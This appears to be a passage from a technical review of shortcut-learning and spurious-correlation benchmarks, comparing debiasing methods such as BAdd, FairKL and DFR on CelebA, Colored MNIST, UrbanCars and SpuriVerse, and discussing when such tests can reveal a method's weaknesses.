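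We can use their figures to check whether CelebA ranks methods in the same order as other datasets. Across the nine methods, the rank correlation of worst-group accuracy is 0.54 between CelebA and Waterbirds and 0.64 between CelebA and the slow SpuCoSun. With only nine methods, we can't reliably distinguish either correlation from zero. Among the five best methods on CelebA, the correlation with SpuCoSun is −0.36. CelebA gives some indication of which methods are weak, but its ranking of the top five methods does not carry over to SpuCoSun.

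### Two shortcuts at once

Real photographs often contain several misleading cues, and a network that loses one can switch to another. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, in *BAdd*, tested this by coloring both the digit and its background in a dataset called FB-Biased-MNIST. Their own method, BAdd, works in three steps:

1. Obtain features b that encode the bias attributes, from a separate network or from the attribute labels.
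2. Train the main network with b added to its features h, so that the last layer computes W(h + b) + ρ. The added features already explain the aligned images, which leaves h to learn from the exceptions.
3. Refit the last layer on h alone.

The next table compares BAdd with ERM and four other methods. The digit columns give accuracy on test images with random colors. The last column gives accuracy on the bias-conflicting images of a CelebA task in which gender is the target and heavy makeup is the bias attribute.

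| Method | Background color, 99% aligned | Background color, 99.9% aligned | Both colors, 99% aligned | CelebA, makeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.8% | 11.8% | 25.5% | 86.7% |
| EnD | 94.8% | 59.5% | 25.7% | 85.3% |
| BC-BB | 95.0% | 30.3% | 40.9% | 81.8% |
| FairKL | 97.9% | 90.5% | 42.0% | 77.9% |
| FLAC | 97.9% | 89.4% | 32.4% | 87.2% |
| BAdd | 98.1% | 91.7% | 69.5% | 92.7% |

BC-BB and FairKL compare pairs of images, and FLAC uses a network that has learned the bias. FairKL and FLAC nearly match BAdd with one color, but with two colors FairKL falls 27 points behind BAdd and FLAC falls 37 points behind.

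The rarity of images in which both colors mislead is a likelier cause of the drop than bias strength. If the two colors vary independently, about 1,200 of the 60,000 training images would have one wrong color but only six would have two, so a network can fit almost every exception by relying on whichever color is correct. Bias strength alone cannot explain the drop, because H(Y|A) for the pair would be about 0.015 nats. That is a slightly weaker bias than in the 99.9% column, where H(Y|A) is 0.010 nats and FairKL scores 90.5%.

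FairKL's gains on digits also didn't carry over to these face tasks. It beat ERM by 79 points on the most biased digits with one color, but trailed it by 9 points on the makeup task and by 16 points (74.7% against 91.1%) with lipstick as the bias attribute. Both face tasks use gender as the target, so they don't show how well FairKL would predict blond hair.

BAdd's results have a limit that matters at extreme bias, because the method assumes that the training set contains some bias-conflicting examples.

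Results can differ even on the same dataset. The task in UrbanCars is to classify a car as an urban or a country model, and the background and a nearby object act as shortcuts. Sarridis and colleagues report that DFR's accuracy is 89.7% on images distributed like the training set and falls by 45.2 points, to 44.5%, when both shortcuts are misleading. Joshi and colleagues report 81.9% for DFR on the worst group of UrbanCars. The two papers may have used different group labels for DFR.

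### When a test set can reveal a shortcut

A method can also win on a benchmark where relying on the shortcut doesn't lower test accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, examine tests of how well models generalize to new kinds of data. On many popular ones, ERM often has the highest accuracy, and models that do better on familiar data also do better on the new data. The paper concludes that these test sets are misspecified because they lack the shifts that would make a shortcut harmful. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that, for a test to be reliable, the misleading correlation must be reversed or sufficiently weakened in the test data.

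The reversed environment of the two-label Colored MNIST meets this condition. The other two environments do not, and ERM matched IRM when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) adds a fourth environment. When color agreed with the label 70% of the time there, accuracy in the reversed environment remained far below accuracy in the others. When color agreed only 20% of the time, the gap narrowed greatly. Having reversed images in training made a large difference, whichever algorithm was used.

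Average accuracy on CelebA's skewed official test set does not meet the condition either, and averages on other test sets can hide the same problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for coherent subsets on which models with higher accuracy on data like their training data do worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test images.

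### Why color is easy to remove

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analyze a simplified problem with d features and several training environments. A part of the features with k dimensions predicts the label in the same way everywhere, and the relation between the label and the other d − k dimensions shifts between environments. Under their assumptions, the number of examples needed per environment grows in proportion to

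k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²)

Here |E| is the number of environments and γ measures how much the misleading relation shifts between them. All else equal, a bias with 3 dimensions, such as a color, requires a hundredth as many examples as one with 300. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples required, and at γ = 0 no number is enough.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds are tractable because their biases have few dimensions and shift strongly, and that problems with subtler biases spread over many features may not be. They also construct problems in which an exhaustive search can find the right feature from a moderate number of examples but, if a related problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm can. They present these as worst cases, not typical benchmarks.

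The experiments on real photographs support the theory less than they appear to. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 76% in the setting labeled low diversity to 89% in the one labeled high diversity. But the high-diversity training data had no shared bias, so ERM should have improved regardless of what the environments contributed. On Colored MNIST with γ = 0, IRM still beat ERM by seven points on the worst group, although the environments in that setting contained no information that could help it.

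### Shortcuts in general vision-language models

General models that take images and text have no single training task with a known bias. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore collected 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. For each remaining question, an image generator made ten images with the cue and ten without it. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, keeps the 124 questions on which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

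All 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing on the original images, and the best reached 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources they scored between 64% and 85%. The scores are low partly because the original questions were selected from ones GPT-4o had missed. With 124 questions, the 95% interval around 37.9% is ±8.5 points, so the best models are not clearly worse than guessing. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current ones.

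The fine-tuning results are more direct evidence of whether bias removal carries over. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images with misleading cues raised its accuracy on cues it had not seen in training from 35.2% to 78.4%. Training on many different shortcuts thus helped the model handle new ones, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell considerably, from 81.2% to 67.2%. Tests with one named bias, such as gender or color, cannot detect either effect.

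### What a cheap test can refute

Failure on Colored MNIST can disprove a general claim about a method, even though success there cannot establish that the method works on other tasks. If a method is claimed to remove any labeled bias and fails to remove a color, that claim is false. The test takes little compute, and a network trained on gray images shows what score is attainable. Adding a second color exposed weaknesses in EnD, FairKL and FLAC that did not appear in the original test.

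This defense is sound, but a failure refutes only the claim that the test covers. For example, IRM's failure on a single training set is not evidence against it. A low score on colored digits also doesn't necessarily predict a low score elsewhere. DFR trails Group DRO by about six points on the version of Colored MNIST with flipped labels, yet it had the highest score on CelebA in the comparison by Bell and colleagues. Someone who used colored digits to screen methods for CelebA might have discarded DFR.

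At extreme bias, a method without outside information cannot score high on both digits and colors in Colored MNIST. If every digit has its own color in the training set, the tasks "name the digit" and "name the color" have the same training images and, apart from the class names, the same labels. The method must therefore learn the same classifier for both, apart from random variation between runs. On test images where digit and color disagree, its accuracies on the two tasks cannot add up to more than 100%, so a method that scores 90% on digits would score at most 10% on colors. Its score on digits would show that it prefers shapes, not that it can ignore whichever attribute the experimenter names.
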